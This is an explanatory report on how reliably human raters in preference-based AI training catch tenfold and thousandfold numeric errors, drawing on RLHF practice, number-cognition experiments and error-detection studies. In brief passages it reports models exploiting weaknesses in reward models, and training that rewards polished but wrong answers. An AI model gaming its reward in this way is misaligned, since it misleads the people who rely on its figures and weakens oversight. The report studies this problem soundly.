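# Order-of-magnitude errors in human feedback on AI answers

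## Tenfold and thousandfold errors, and how ratings train a model

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human feedback. A rater, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The company then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones people picked. This method works only as well as raters can tell good answers from bad. Some bad answers are fine except for one figure, such as a drug dose, a budget or an engineering load, that is ten or a thousand times too large or too small. If raters miss these errors, or notice them but give them little weight, their choices will do little to teach the model to avoid them.

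Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) to give a child weighing 20 kg. At 15 mg per kilogram, the dose is 300 mg. One answer gives that figure in two plain lines. Another has headings, explains how long to wait between doses and which symptoms call for a doctor, and puts the dose at 3,000 mg. That is 150 mg per kilogram, at which doctors begin to worry about liver damage. A rater who multiplies 20 by 15 will reject the second answer, but one who reads for clarity and completeness could reasonably prefer it.

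Larger errors can be harder to see. Adult doses of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine are in micrograms. If an answer recommends 100 milligrams instead of 100 micrograms, the dose is a thousand times too high, but the number 100 is still correct and the common abbreviations for the units, mg and mcg, differ by only one letter.

### The size of an error and the routes to it

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the paracetamol answer is off by one order of magnitude and the levothyroxine answer by three. A magnitude error is a stated quantity that is wrong by a factor of ten or more, in either direction. Doses and national budgets differ so much in scale that comparing errors across them takes a common measure, the log error:

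log error = | log10 (stated value ÷ true value) |

An answer of 3,000 mg has a ratio of 10 and a log error of 1. An answer of 30 mg has a ratio of 0.1, whose logarithm is −1, so its log error is also 1. An answer of 330 mg instead of 300 mg has a log error of about 0.04.

The measure leaves out harm by design. If a child should get 300 mg of paracetamol, doses of 30 mg and 3,000 mg have the same log error, but the first leaves the child feverish and the second may put the child in hospital. Doubling a dose has a log error of only 0.3 but can be dangerous with some medicines. An error's severity, meaning the harm it would do if someone acted on it, needs a separate judgement.

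Magnitude errors arise in several ordinary ways:

| Route | Example | Factor | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slipped decimal | 3,000 mg of paracetamol for 300 mg | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong unit | 100 milligrams of levothyroxine for 100 micrograms | 1,000 | 3 |
| Million for billion | A budget of 4 billion dollars given as 4 million | 1,000 | 3 |
| Dropped factor | 15 mg of paracetamol, because the answer leaves out the child's weight | 20 | 1.3 |

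The factor need not be a power of ten. Writing "minutes" instead of "hours" makes a figure wrong by a factor of 60, which is a base-10 log error of about 1.8.

How the error arose also affects what a checker would have to do. A dropped factor shows up in the working, if the answer includes any, but a unit error can occur even when the arithmetic is correct. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) reproduces a case in which the model Mistral Small 4 had to give the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3630 centimetres, then gave its final answer as 3630 metres, a hundredfold error. Someone who checked only the multiplication would have missed it. When "million" is written instead of "billion", there is often no working to check, so the reader needs to have some idea already of how big the budget should be.

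Current models calculate well, and such errors are a small minority of their answers. The five openly available models in Atta-Duncan's test solved roughly 97 to 99.6 per cent of plainly worded quantity problems, though one made many exact power-of-ten errors when the same quantities were given in smaller units. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) found in *Fragile Thoughts* that changing units partway through a worked solution still lowered the accuracy of mid-sized models by more than 5 per cent. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, surveys a wider set of failures with magnitudes and scientific notation in models that do well on Olympiad-level problems, but much of that evidence dates from 2023 to 2025.

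### From one choice to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers, and has it write two or more answers to each of many prompts. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that these answers should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in their habits and feedback on a similar model's answers is more useful.

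A rater then makes a preference comparison, a judgement of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The form often lets the rater mark how much better. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale covers the same range without a tie. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work used the eight-point scale, but that the developers, as in other projects, reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training on it.

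Those pairs of winners and losers train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. At first, its scores are arbitrary. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to score the rater's choice a little higher and the other answer a little lower. This usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the gap between two scores to the chance that a person prefers one answer. After tens of thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has read. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes single-score models as still the standard in RLHF, and warns that the one number can hide which quality of an answer drove the judgement.

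In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how much the language model changes. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the same pairs of answers and the raters' choices between them, including the mistaken ones.

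Suppose the rater prefers the polished paracetamol answer. The training data now holds the prompt, the winning text and the losing text, but not the reason for the choice. Training on this pair pushes the reward model to give higher scores to whatever sets the winner apart, including its headings, its length, its advice on when to see a doctor and its 3,000 mg dose. One pair changes the scores very little. But headings and length also appear in thousands of pairs on unrelated subjects, where raters may well prefer them again, while the paracetamol dose for a 20 kg child does not appear in those pairs. The most likely lasting effect is therefore a higher score for polish, with no pressure to get the dose right.

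A correct choice by the rater is also ambiguous as training data. If the rater picks the two-line answer, the comparison is equally strong evidence for preferring 300 mg, brevity and a lack of headings. Only many more pairs, in which raters reject wrong figures whatever the style, can separate the dose from the style.

An answer can also win a comparison and still be wrong. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown. Suppose the correct dose is 300 mg, and one answer gives 3,000 mg and the other 30,000 mg. A careful rater picks 3,000 mg, and the label is a good one. The model can learn from that pair that the lower dose was better, but not that the correct dose is 300 mg.

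Raters also seldom get the chance to teach a model about magnitude. If one answer in a hundred contained a magnitude error, and the errors fell independently, about one pair in fifty would set a wrong figure against a right one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one of the largest recent public sets of human comparisons, has just over 40,000 samples. At that assumed error rate, and if every prompt called for a figure, about 800 of them would be such pairs. If raters habitually missed the errors in those pairs, the overall quality of the ratings would barely drop.

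### What else supplies the reward in 2026

Human comparisons are still used in training, now alongside several other signals. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers the company engages through data platforms. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown.

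Cost is the main reason to use an automated judge, a language model that takes the rater's place. Lambert says serious human data collection costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A statistical survey with the same title as his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue at much lower cost. It adds that AI feedback inherits many of the same problems, and that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. For the paracetamol pair, a model would make the choice instead of a person, and the rest of the procedure would stay the same.

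Rubrics change more, because they split the quality of an answer into separate criteria. An automated judge assesses each criterion, and the developer's software combines the results into a reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. A criterion such as "gives a dose of about 300 mg" would force the judge to look at the figure, which an overall comparison does not. But a person or a model has to write that criterion first, and the judge has to apply it properly. *JudgmentBench* (2026) treats rubrics and preferences as the two main kinds of feedback where no automatic check exists, and cites reports that rubric-based training did better than some direct scoring methods in medicine and science.

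When a program can check an answer, developers don't need an opinion on it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives mathematical correctness and running code as the typical cases, and describes rubrics as most useful for qualities that no outside check can decide, such as safety or the quality of an answer's explanation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes much the same trade-off: automatic checks are reliable but need a checkable outcome, while reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque.

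NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* technical report, from June 2026, shows how one developer combines these methods. NVIDIA first trained the model with automatically checkable rewards on a broad range of tasks, including mathematics, code and chat. It also trained specialised "teacher" models and used them to improve the main one. The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF with a reward model that compares two answers and can follow written principles. For instruction-following, either a program or an automated judge checked the answers. NVIDIA observed that larger models increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model is smaller or less capable.

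The same sum can get very different scrutiny in a mixed system like this. If "15 mg/kg for a 20 kg child" is a textbook exercise with a stored answer of 300 mg, a program can check it and will reject 3,000 every time. When a worried parent asks the same thing in a chat, a person, or a model standing in for one, is more likely to judge the answer as a whole. Automatic checking has taken over much of the work where magnitude errors were already easiest to catch. Advice, estimates and explanations that include a figure still depend largely on judgement.

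### Noticing, choosing and penalising

It is easy to ask whether raters "catch" magnitude errors and to mean several things at once. Three questions need separate answers:

1. Does the rater notice that the figure is wrong?
2. Does noticing it change which answer the rater chooses?
3. Does the penalty grow with the severity of the error?

To notice the error, a rater needs something to check the figure against, such as a quick sum or a memory of the usual dose. Comparing two answers can help, because a rater who sees 300 mg in one and 3,000 mg in the other knows that they cannot both be right. The rater still may not know which is wrong, and will see no conflict if both answers make the same mistake. Detection can be measured as the share of wrong figures that a checker marks as wrong. This detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, the share of correct figures marked as wrong,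 because a checker who marked every figure as wrong would catch every error.

Noticing an error may not change which answer a rater chooses. The rater might dismiss an extra zero as a typo in a much better answer, or follow instructions to judge overall helpfulness. Lambert lists several influences on preferences that have little to do with accuracy, including an answer's length, formatting and opening words. An experiment that pays people to find errors can measure detection well without showing which answer the same people would prefer.

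Training data can lose the severity of an error even when the rater does everything right. Say the rater rejects the 3,000 mg answer and, in another pair, rejects an answer that has the dose right but misspells the drug's name. Each becomes one loss in the data. A mark of "much better" could have distinguished the two errors, but that information is lost once the developer reduces the marks to winners and losers. Some of the difference can survive across many raters if nearly all of them reject the overdose and only a bare majority reject the misspelling. But that difference reflects how widely raters agree rather than how badly the child could be hurt.

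Automatic checks in their usual form don't distinguish small errors from large ones either. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes them as giving 1 to an answer that passes and 0 to any other, so if a check accepts only 300 mg, answers of 310 mg and 300,000 mg both get 0. A rubric can put more weight on a dangerous dose than on a missing heading, but only if its writer decides how much more. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that checking whether an answer is correct does not by itself determine how much to reward it.

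## Laboratory studies of how people judge very large and very small numbers

Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge the size of numbers. Volunteers in these studies marked numbers on lines, ranked government programmes by cost and rated their fear of a disease. They were not asked to compare AI answers, but the results bear on whether ordinary readers can tell a million from a billion and whether they react more strongly to larger figures.

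### One million on a line to one billion

In *Testing the Effectiveness of a Number-based Classroom Exercise*, Guay, Chandler and colleagues call the number-line task the most commonly used measure of how well someone understands the size of numbers. A participant sees a blank line with a number at each end and marks where another number belongs. Educated adults do well on lines that end at 100 or 1,000.

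In 2013 Landy, Silbert and Goldin published two experiments in which American adults placed much larger numbers, on lines that ran up to a billion. The samples were modest, according to Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers*, a magazine account of the work. About half of the participants put large numbers roughly where they belong. A large minority, about 35 per cent, put one million about halfway between one thousand and one billion. Its correct position, as a share of the line's length, is:

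(1,000,000 − 1,000) ÷ (1,000,000,000 − 1,000) ≈ 0.001

On a metre-long number line ending at one billion, one million belongs a millimetre from the left-hand end. These participants put it near the middle, where 500 million belongs.

They were consistent about it, too. Within each half of the line they spaced the numbers evenly, as though "thousand", "million" and "billion" were neighbouring items on a list, like one, two and three. Older theories expected something else from people who misplace large numbers: a logarithmic pattern, in which every tenfold step takes up the same length of line. The patterns agree about one million and then part ways:

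| Number | Correct position | Scale words evenly spaced | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 million | 1% | 50.5% | 67% |
| 100 million | 10% | 55% | 83% |
| 500 million | 50% | 75% | 95% |

In the earlier example, a 4-billion-dollar budget was given as 4 million. Someone who spaces the scale words evenly will still see that the two amounts differ, but will misjudge by how much. To that person, going from a thousand to a million seems to add as much as going from a million to a billion, when it really adds a thousandth as much. If the habit carries over to rating, it should affect how bad raters think the error is more than whether they notice it. Landy's team found a hint that the habit affects judgement, as participants who spaced the words evenly also tended to be more optimistic about largely ineffective strategies in imaginary political scenarios.

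The same people were generally good at comparing amounts that share a scale word, such as 2 million and 800 million. But Nautilus reports that many of them treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly identical, and that writing out the zeros instead of the words did not help. Those two amounts differ by only a factor of two, so confusing them is a much smaller mistake than an order-of-magnitude error.

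In *Categories of Large Numbers in Line Estimation* (2017), Landy, Charlesworth and Ottmar later looked for jumps in people's responses near the points where one scale word changes to the next. They found jumps in most or all participants, even the accurate ones. Accurate participants exaggerated the differences between numbers within a category, while inaccurate participants pulled their marks towards the category's centre. Pulling towards the centre would make 3 million and 300 million look more alike than they are, which could make a slipped decimal harder to notice when the word "million" stays the same.

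Bizer, Soroka and Gasparovic (2019), in *The Challenge of Comprehending Very Large Numbers*, found almost the opposite with a different task. They asked people how many trash cans it would take to hold quantities of marbles ranging from 20,000 to 4 billion. Participants distinguished between orders of magnitude but not between values within the same order. This ability would help people catch magnitude errors, but the finding comes from a conference poster and deserves less weight than the line experiments.

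People seem to misjudge very large numbers partly because they are unfamiliar with them. In *Using analogy to learn about phenomena at scales outside human perception*, students' marks were off by an average of 23 millimetres on a billion-scale line and 12 millimetres on a million-scale one. The researchers suggest that people have become used to a million through things like house prices. Practice with feedback reduced the billion-scale error to about the level of the million-scale one.

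### What a misplaced mark means

The 35 per cent figure does not measure how many raters would miss a million-for-billion slip, partly because the task used an evenly spaced line. Spotting a magnitude error depends on ratios, but an evenly spaced line rewards people for getting differences right. One million and 10 million belong at 0.1 and 1 per cent of the way along, so a participant who places them correctly puts them almost on top of each other. A participant who spaced numbers logarithmically would score very badly, yet would put the same clear distance between any figure and its tenfold error. A participant's score therefore does not reliably show whether they would notice an extra zero.

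Psychologists also disagree about what the marks measure. In *Knowledge on the line*, Chesney and Matthews (2013) took ranges that adults normally handle well and wrote the numbers in unfamiliar formats, which made the adults' placements look logarithmic. Their sense of quantity had presumably not changed, so at least some bad placements must come from trouble reading the notation. Other critics argue that people solve the task with tricks, such as finding the midpoint and working out proportions from there. But Qin, Kim and Opfer reviewed the evidence in *Varieties of Number-Line Estimation* and concluded that people's internal sense of magnitude plays the largest part.

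The dispute matters less for raters than for psychologists, because a rater confused by unfamiliar notation such as "4 × 10⁶" or "mcg" is as likely to miss an error as one with a poor sense of quantity. But the two problems would need different remedies and would appear in different sets of answers.

It is also unclear how general the difficulty with large numbers is. In *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities*, Kreis, Groß and Pachur (2024) asked about 300 people to place numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000 and about 290 others to place numbers on a line from 0 to 100 million. Typical placements were off by 6 per cent of the target number on the short line and 7 per cent on the long one. The researchers suggest that participants may have mentally crossed out the trailing zeros, turning 48,600,000 back into 486. They also point out that their line stopped at 100 million, whereas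 Landy's went up to a billion. Their participants therefore never had to cross from "million" to "billion", which is where Landy's went wrong.

### Government budgets

Raters have to use figures to choose between answers. Budget experiments resemble that task more closely than placing numbers on a line does. *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect* (Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues, 2022) reports four such experiments, each with about 400 Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers were looking for magnitude neglect, which means responding much the same to quantities that differ by large factors.

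In the spring of 2020, each participant read about one possible pandemic relief measure and rated from 0 to 100 how effective it would be. Some read about a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion. Others read about a payment to each taxpayer of either $1,200 or $24,000. In both cases, the larger amount was 20 times the smaller. The larger amount raised the average rating by about 35 points for individual payments but by only about 10 for national packages.

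A purely logarithmic sense of number would produce equal gaps, because the ratios are equal. The paper concluded that people's sense of size must flatten out even faster than a logarithm does. A simpler explanation may be that people know what $24,000 would do for them, but could reasonably doubt that a government which spends 20 times as much will do anything like 20 times as much good. A rating of effectiveness reflects opinions about policy as well as a sense of size. But the participants' task did resemble scoring a single AI answer on its own, because each of them saw one amount with nothing to compare it with.

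The next two experiments used a task with correct answers. Participants saw eight government programmes with their prices, for three seconds each, and then ranked them by cost from memory. A perfect ranking earned a $5 bonus. Some participants saw national totals, while others saw the cost per person, so a $3 billion programme was shown as $10. Eight programmes make 28 pairs, and random guessing would put 14 of them in the right order on average. People who saw national totals averaged 17.9 correct pairs, and people who saw the cost per person averaged 19.2.

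The researchers repeated the experiment with a unit nobody uses, to test whether the earlier result arose only because $10 is a more familiar amount than $3 billion. The unit was the "capitol dome", worth $20 million, the estimated cost of the materials in the dome of the US Capitol. The programmes' prices ranged from 1 to 750 domes. Participants who saw prices in domes ordered 19.9 pairs correctly, compared with 18.3 for those who saw dollars. Familiarity can't explain that gain, so smaller numbers must be easier to handle whatever the unit.

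These scores are low for programmes whose costs differed by a factor of up to 750, probably mostly because participants had only three seconds to memorise each price. A rater can look at a figure for as long as the job allows, and can look again. The difference between the groups is more informative, because they had the same three seconds and the same bonus. That difference was small, between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations. Rescaling raised the share of pairs people got right from about 65 per cent to about 70.

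The last experiment looks most like a preference comparison. Participants saw two programmes with their prices, one always in the millions and the other in the billions, and chose which one to fund. In four of the eight pairs, the programmes had the same purpose and the same grade for effectiveness, so price was the only sensible reason to choose between them. People who saw national totals picked the cheaper programme 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with 69.4 per cent for those who saw the cost per person.

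The 37 per cent figure is not a measure of how many choices ignored a gap between millions and billions, because the averages include the four pairs in which the programmes had different aims and grades. In those pairs, a person might have good reasons to fund the more expensive programme. Some people may also have assumed that a programme costing billions must do more, whatever its grade. But both groups faced the same kinds of pairs, and changing how the price was presented shifted 6.5 per cent of the choices. A price per person may also feel more personal than a national total, and this time there were no domes to rule that out.

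The funding result suggests that raters comparing two AI answers can give too little weight to a large gap between the figures they see, at least when the figures are in the millions and billions. It does not show how often raters would overlook a wrong figure, because every price in the experiment was correct as far as participants knew, and nobody asked them to look for mistakes.

### Ten, a hundred and a thousand deaths

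People can understand a number and still not react to it. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012, *The Risks We Dread*) tested this with a control that the budget experiments lacked. They told participants that an unknown, deadly disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. Each participant saw only one of the numbers.

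Among 83 students in Granada, fear of a disease was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but no higher for 1,000 deaths than for 100. The researchers saw the same pattern with a leak of poisonous fumes from a factory and with an earthquake. Those two experiments had only 30 participants each, about ten for each number of deaths, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest increase. The disease result is better supported, because a later experiment with 138 students replicated it.

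The researchers tested whether people saw 100 and 1,000 as much the same. They asked some participants to rate how large the bare numbers were, and others how upset they would be to lose that many euros. On an 11-point scale, 1,000 scored about 2 points higher than 100 as a bare number in one experiment and 1.6 points higher in another. As a loss in euros, it scored 1.3 points higher. So people could tell the numbers apart and responded to the difference when money was at stake, even though their fear of the disease stayed level.

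Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think that fear peaks when a threat could kill everyone a person regularly deals with, which is usually around 100 people. Their evidence is mixed. The median number of deaths that participants said would frighten them most was 100, fairly close to the median social circle of 77. But across individuals, the size of a person's circle was only weakly correlated (0.11) with the number they gave. It could also be that a disease that kills 100 people in your town in a week is already about as frightening as a disease can be.

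Either way, raters may well do something similar with overdoses. A rater who recognises 3,000 mg of paracetamol as dangerous for a small child may give that answer the lowest mark on the form, leaving no lower mark for 30,000 mg. The rater has then noticed both errors and rejected both answers, but cannot record that the second is more severe. This is a milder failure than overlooking the figure, but it could still matter if a developer wanted a model to avoid the worst errors most.

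### Knowing roughly what the figure should be

Participants need no outside knowledge for the number-line task, because they are given both ends of the scale, but people do need it to spot an absurd dose. A parent who could not place a million correctly on a number line may know that an adult paracetamol tablet contains 500 mg, and will balk at giving a child six at once.

Kreis and colleagues tested how closely the two abilities are correlated. In two experiments, 286 and 592 German speakers estimated the populations of several dozen countries and then did a number-line task. The researchers scored each population estimate with the same formula as the log error. Participants' median errors averaged about 0.35, a factor of 2.2.

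That is accurate enough to catch many magnitude errors. Belgium has about 11.6 million people. Someone who overestimates by a factor of 2.2 thinks it has about 26 million, so an answer of 116 million would still seem more than four times too high. A thousandfold error would put Belgium's population at 11.6 billion, which is more than the world's. But half of each participant's estimates were, by definition, worse than that participant's median, and the least accurate person in each experiment was typically off by more than a factor of ten.

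People who did better on the number line also made better estimates, but only slightly. Each standard deviation of accuracy on the line went with 0.09 standard deviations of accuracy about populations in one experiment and 0.04 in the other. Knowledge of the subject was a stronger predictor, at 0.17, even though the researchers measured it with a single question about how often people had engaged with the topic. This is the best reason not to use number-line scores to predict what raters will miss. A company that wanted raters who could catch wrong populations would learn more by asking about their interest in geography than by giving them a number-line test.

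*Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared how well people estimated magnitudes from charts with how well they used the charts to make decisions. Many people who estimated poorly still decided well, possibly because they used one rule of thumb for estimating and another for deciding. Likewise, a rater can reject a dose that is ten times too high with only a vague sense that it is far too much.

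People need some familiarity with a subject to have even a vague sense of its quantities. Most adults have a rough idea of how many people live in Belgium, but far fewer have one for the load on a steel beam or the dose of a drug they have never taken.

### Very small quantities and unfamiliar units

Many of the figures that are most dangerous to get wrong are small, such as doses in micrograms, concentrations and fractions of a millimetre, but the number-line evidence here mostly concerns decimals of ordinary size. *Money counts* (Grimalda, Ottoboni and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Iuculano and Butterworth asked adults and ten-year-olds to place whole numbers from 0 to 100, decimals and fractions from 0 to 1, and sums of money up to one pound on a number line. Participants handled whole numbers, decimals and money in much the same way, but were slower and made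 more errors with fractions.

That is mildly reassuring about decimals themselves, but a participant can place 0.37 between 0 and 1 by treating it as 37 out of 100, and this method gives no practice in telling 0.004 from 0.04. The line is also a poor tool for tiny quantities. On a 10-centimetre line from 0 to 1, the correct marks for 0.001 and 0.01 are less than a millimetre apart, so the width of a pencil stroke would hide a tenfold error.

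Grimalda and colleagues list the leftmost digit among the cues that sway people when they compare prices. If readers also rely on leading digits in other figures, they may miss a misplaced decimal point, because it doesn't change the first nonzero digit. That digit is 3 in both 0.3 and 0.03, and in both 300 and 3,000.

Units may be a bigger problem than decimals. Just before the euro came in, Dehaene and Marques asked students at European universities to estimate prices in their own currency and in euros. Grimalda and colleagues recount that the students had a less precise sense of prices in euros. They could read the numbers but had not yet bought anything with euros. Their estimates improved after the changeover, most of all for things that people bought often. Raters get similar practice with grams and litres, but unless they work in a pharmacy or take the drug themselves, they get very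 little with micrograms of levothyroxine, so 100 milligrams may look like an ordinary dose.

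## Experiments in which people check text and AI answers for mistakes

A rater can know roughly what a dose should be and still miss a wrong one. An experiment could measure how often this happens by taking good AI answers, making one figure in each ten times too large or too small, and recording how far the ratings fall. No one appears to have published such an experiment. The closest published experiments either put magnitude errors into text unrelated to AI or study AI answers that mostly contain other kinds of mistakes.

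### Altered numbers in ordinary text

*Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities of Language Models* (Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2025) comes closest to testing whether people can recognize wrong numbers. The researchers collected 5,000 passages from news headlines, scientific papers, Wikipedia, financial tweets and reading-comprehension texts, and made a copy of each with one number altered. The resulting set of 10,000 passages, called BeNEDect, is mainly for testing language models, but people also judged 600 of the passages. Each person saw a passage with one number pointed out and decided, without searching the internet, whether that number was an error.

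The published percentages work out to roughly these counts:

| | Checker said "error" | Checker said "correct" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 190 | 109 | 299 |
| Correct numbers | 21 | 280 | 301 |

The first row gives the detection rate and the second gives the false alarm rate:

detection rate = 190 ÷ 299 ≈ 63.5%

false alarm rate = 21 ÷ 301 ≈ 7%

T0, an older language model, labelled almost every number an error, so it caught 99.8 per cent of the errors but also rejected 99.6 per cent of the correct numbers. An early 2024 version of GPT-4 caught 74 per cent of the errors, more than the people did, but also rejected 26 per cent of the correct numbers.

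Most of the errors were smaller than an order of magnitude, so the 63.5 per cent is not a detection rate for magnitude errors. Sakamoto and colleagues altered numbers by adding or subtracting an amount between 0.1 and 1,000, multiplying by a factor, or swapping in an unrelated number from another passage. Six of the fourteen possible factors were powers of ten (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 10, 100 and 1,000). If the three methods came up equally often, about one error in seven was a magnitude error made by multiplication. Many others were as slight as a date off by one year. When people sorted a sample of 1,500 errors by type, they classed nearly a third as undetectable.

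Large errors were much easier to catch. People had high detection rates for numbers multiplied by 100, 1,000, 0.01 or 0.001. They did badly when a number was half or double its true value, or when it was off by 1 or 10. In discussing these results, Sakamoto and colleagues didn't put tenfold errors in either group. Detection rates for tenfold errors, such as a decimal point slipped by one place, may well fall somewhere in between.

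The results for each size may also be based on very few cases. If the three methods came up equally often, the 600 passages contained only about seven errors for each factor.

People did well at spotting numbers that were far too small, but they often didn't need to know what size to expect. About four in five of the numbers in the original passages were whole numbers, and dividing a whole number by 100 or 1,000 usually turns it into a decimal. A reader who has no idea how big weddings are can still see that 0.045 people can't have come to one. Numbers of an impossible type, such as fractions of a person or negative heights, were the most common errors in the sorted sample, at 34 per cent. Another 17 per cent were possible in form but implausible in size, such as a height of 30.6 metres. Readers can rarely spot a wrong drug dose from its form alone, because 0.3 mg and 0.03 mg both look like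 doses.

Multiplying a whole number by 100 or 1,000 leaves it whole, so catching those errors is better evidence that people notice size. But some of the passages came from history articles and reports of American football games, where many of the numbers are probably years and scores, and most readers know roughly what those should be. Most readers would notice an error if a composer were said to have died in the year 179,100, but far fewer would notice if a steel beam's load were given as a hundred times its real value.

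The checkers' knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered a good deal. They were graduate students and researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. Sakamoto and colleagues rated their knowledge as excellent for sentences from scientific papers, where 26 per cent of the errors were classed as undetectable, and poor for financial tweets, where the share was 49 per cent. Brevity doesn't explain the difference, because headlines were about half as long as the tweets and had a share of 31 per cent. The tweets also contained the most decimals, about a third of their numbers, so fewer of the alterations would have produced a telltale fraction. Doses and engineering figures resemble financial tweets more than headlines, both in how unfamiliar the subject is to the checkers and in the use of decimals.

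These checkers had several advantages over a rater. The suspicious number was already marked, so they didn't have to find it. They had nothing else to judge and no well-written answer to impress them. They also knew the number might be wrong, and it was wrong half the time.

That even split matters because a rater's suspicions are much less reliable when errors are rare. Suppose a rater as good as these checkers reads 10,000 figures in AI answers, and 1 per cent of them are wrong. The rater catches about 64 of the 100 wrong figures but also suspects 7 per cent of the 9,900 correct ones, which is 693, so only about one suspicion in twelve is justified. Even a rater who caught every error, but raised as many false alarms, would be right only about one time in eight. Marking answers down on suspicion alone would therefore mostly penalise correct ones, while a rater who looked up every doubtful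 figure would usually find nothing wrong. After a few days, many raters would probably stop looking figures up, and would then raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors.

### When nobody points to the wrong number

People are much less suspicious when they have no reason to expect a mistake. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave American undergraduates six maths problems and an on-screen calculator. For 120 of the students, the calculator added 15 per cent to the correct answer on two problems. One problem asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator displayed 60 instead of 52.

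The researchers counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or ignored the calculator and entered the right answer. Of the 94 students who used the calculator for the grandmother's age, 20 (21 per cent) did one or the other. On the other problem, which involved dividing a tuition bill by 12, only 8 of 109 (7 per cent) did. When the researchers invited feedback at the end, 4 of the 120 students mentioned doubts about the calculator.

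An error of 15 per cent has a log error of only 0.06, so these rates are weak evidence about tenfold errors. In a second study, LaCour and colleagues raised the distortion to 120 per cent and included other faults, such as a minus sign on an answer that should have been positive. As in the first study, students with better number skills were more likely to become suspicious. In a third study, the researchers offered a reward for good performance. The students solved more of the problems correctly but were no more suspicious of the calculator. Paying raters for quality might likewise make them work harder without making them doubt the figures they are given.

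Raters of AI answers are in a slightly better position than these students, because they know that AI makes mistakes. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores because it could be wrong, but did not tell them that some of the AI's scores had been deliberately changed by at least two points.

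The analysis covered 26 false scores, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. The experts rated how far they agreed with each score that the AI appeared to have given. Their ratings would distinguish a randomly chosen false score from a randomly chosen sound one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The experts were therefore not simply copying the AI, but they did not reliably detect the false scores, even though they had already watched and scored each video themselves and knew that the AI could be wrong.

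When the researchers had not altered the AI's scores, seeing them brought the experts' own scores closer to the reference scores, reducing the average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Trusting the AI usually helped, which makes the experts' mistakes easier to understand. A score for teaching quality is also partly a matter of opinion. A dose that is ten times too high is more clearly wrong, but only to someone who knows the right dose.

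### What crowd workers penalise in AI answers

A rater has to weigh a wrong figure against everything else in an answer. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined how raters do this, using models that are now long out of date. One group of crowd workers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by AI. Other workers gave the same texts overall scores from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

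The researchers then used regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

The workers who gave the overall scores may have noticed the factual errors but not minded them much, or they may not have noticed them. The regression can't show which, because different people marked the errors. But the pay suggests that the scorers had little time to check anything. Hosking and colleagues paid 30 pence for scoring a pair of answers, a median of more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than a minute and a half on each pair. That included reading the request, which for a news summary contained the whole article. People working at that speed notice a refusal at once but are unlikely to look up a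 figure.

The workers who marked errors had twice the pay per pair and instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They still missed a great deal, as a follow-up experiment showed. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative, and had crowd workers mark the errors in the answers. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, leaving out answers in which the model refused to respond:

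| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers | Crowd rate ÷ researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

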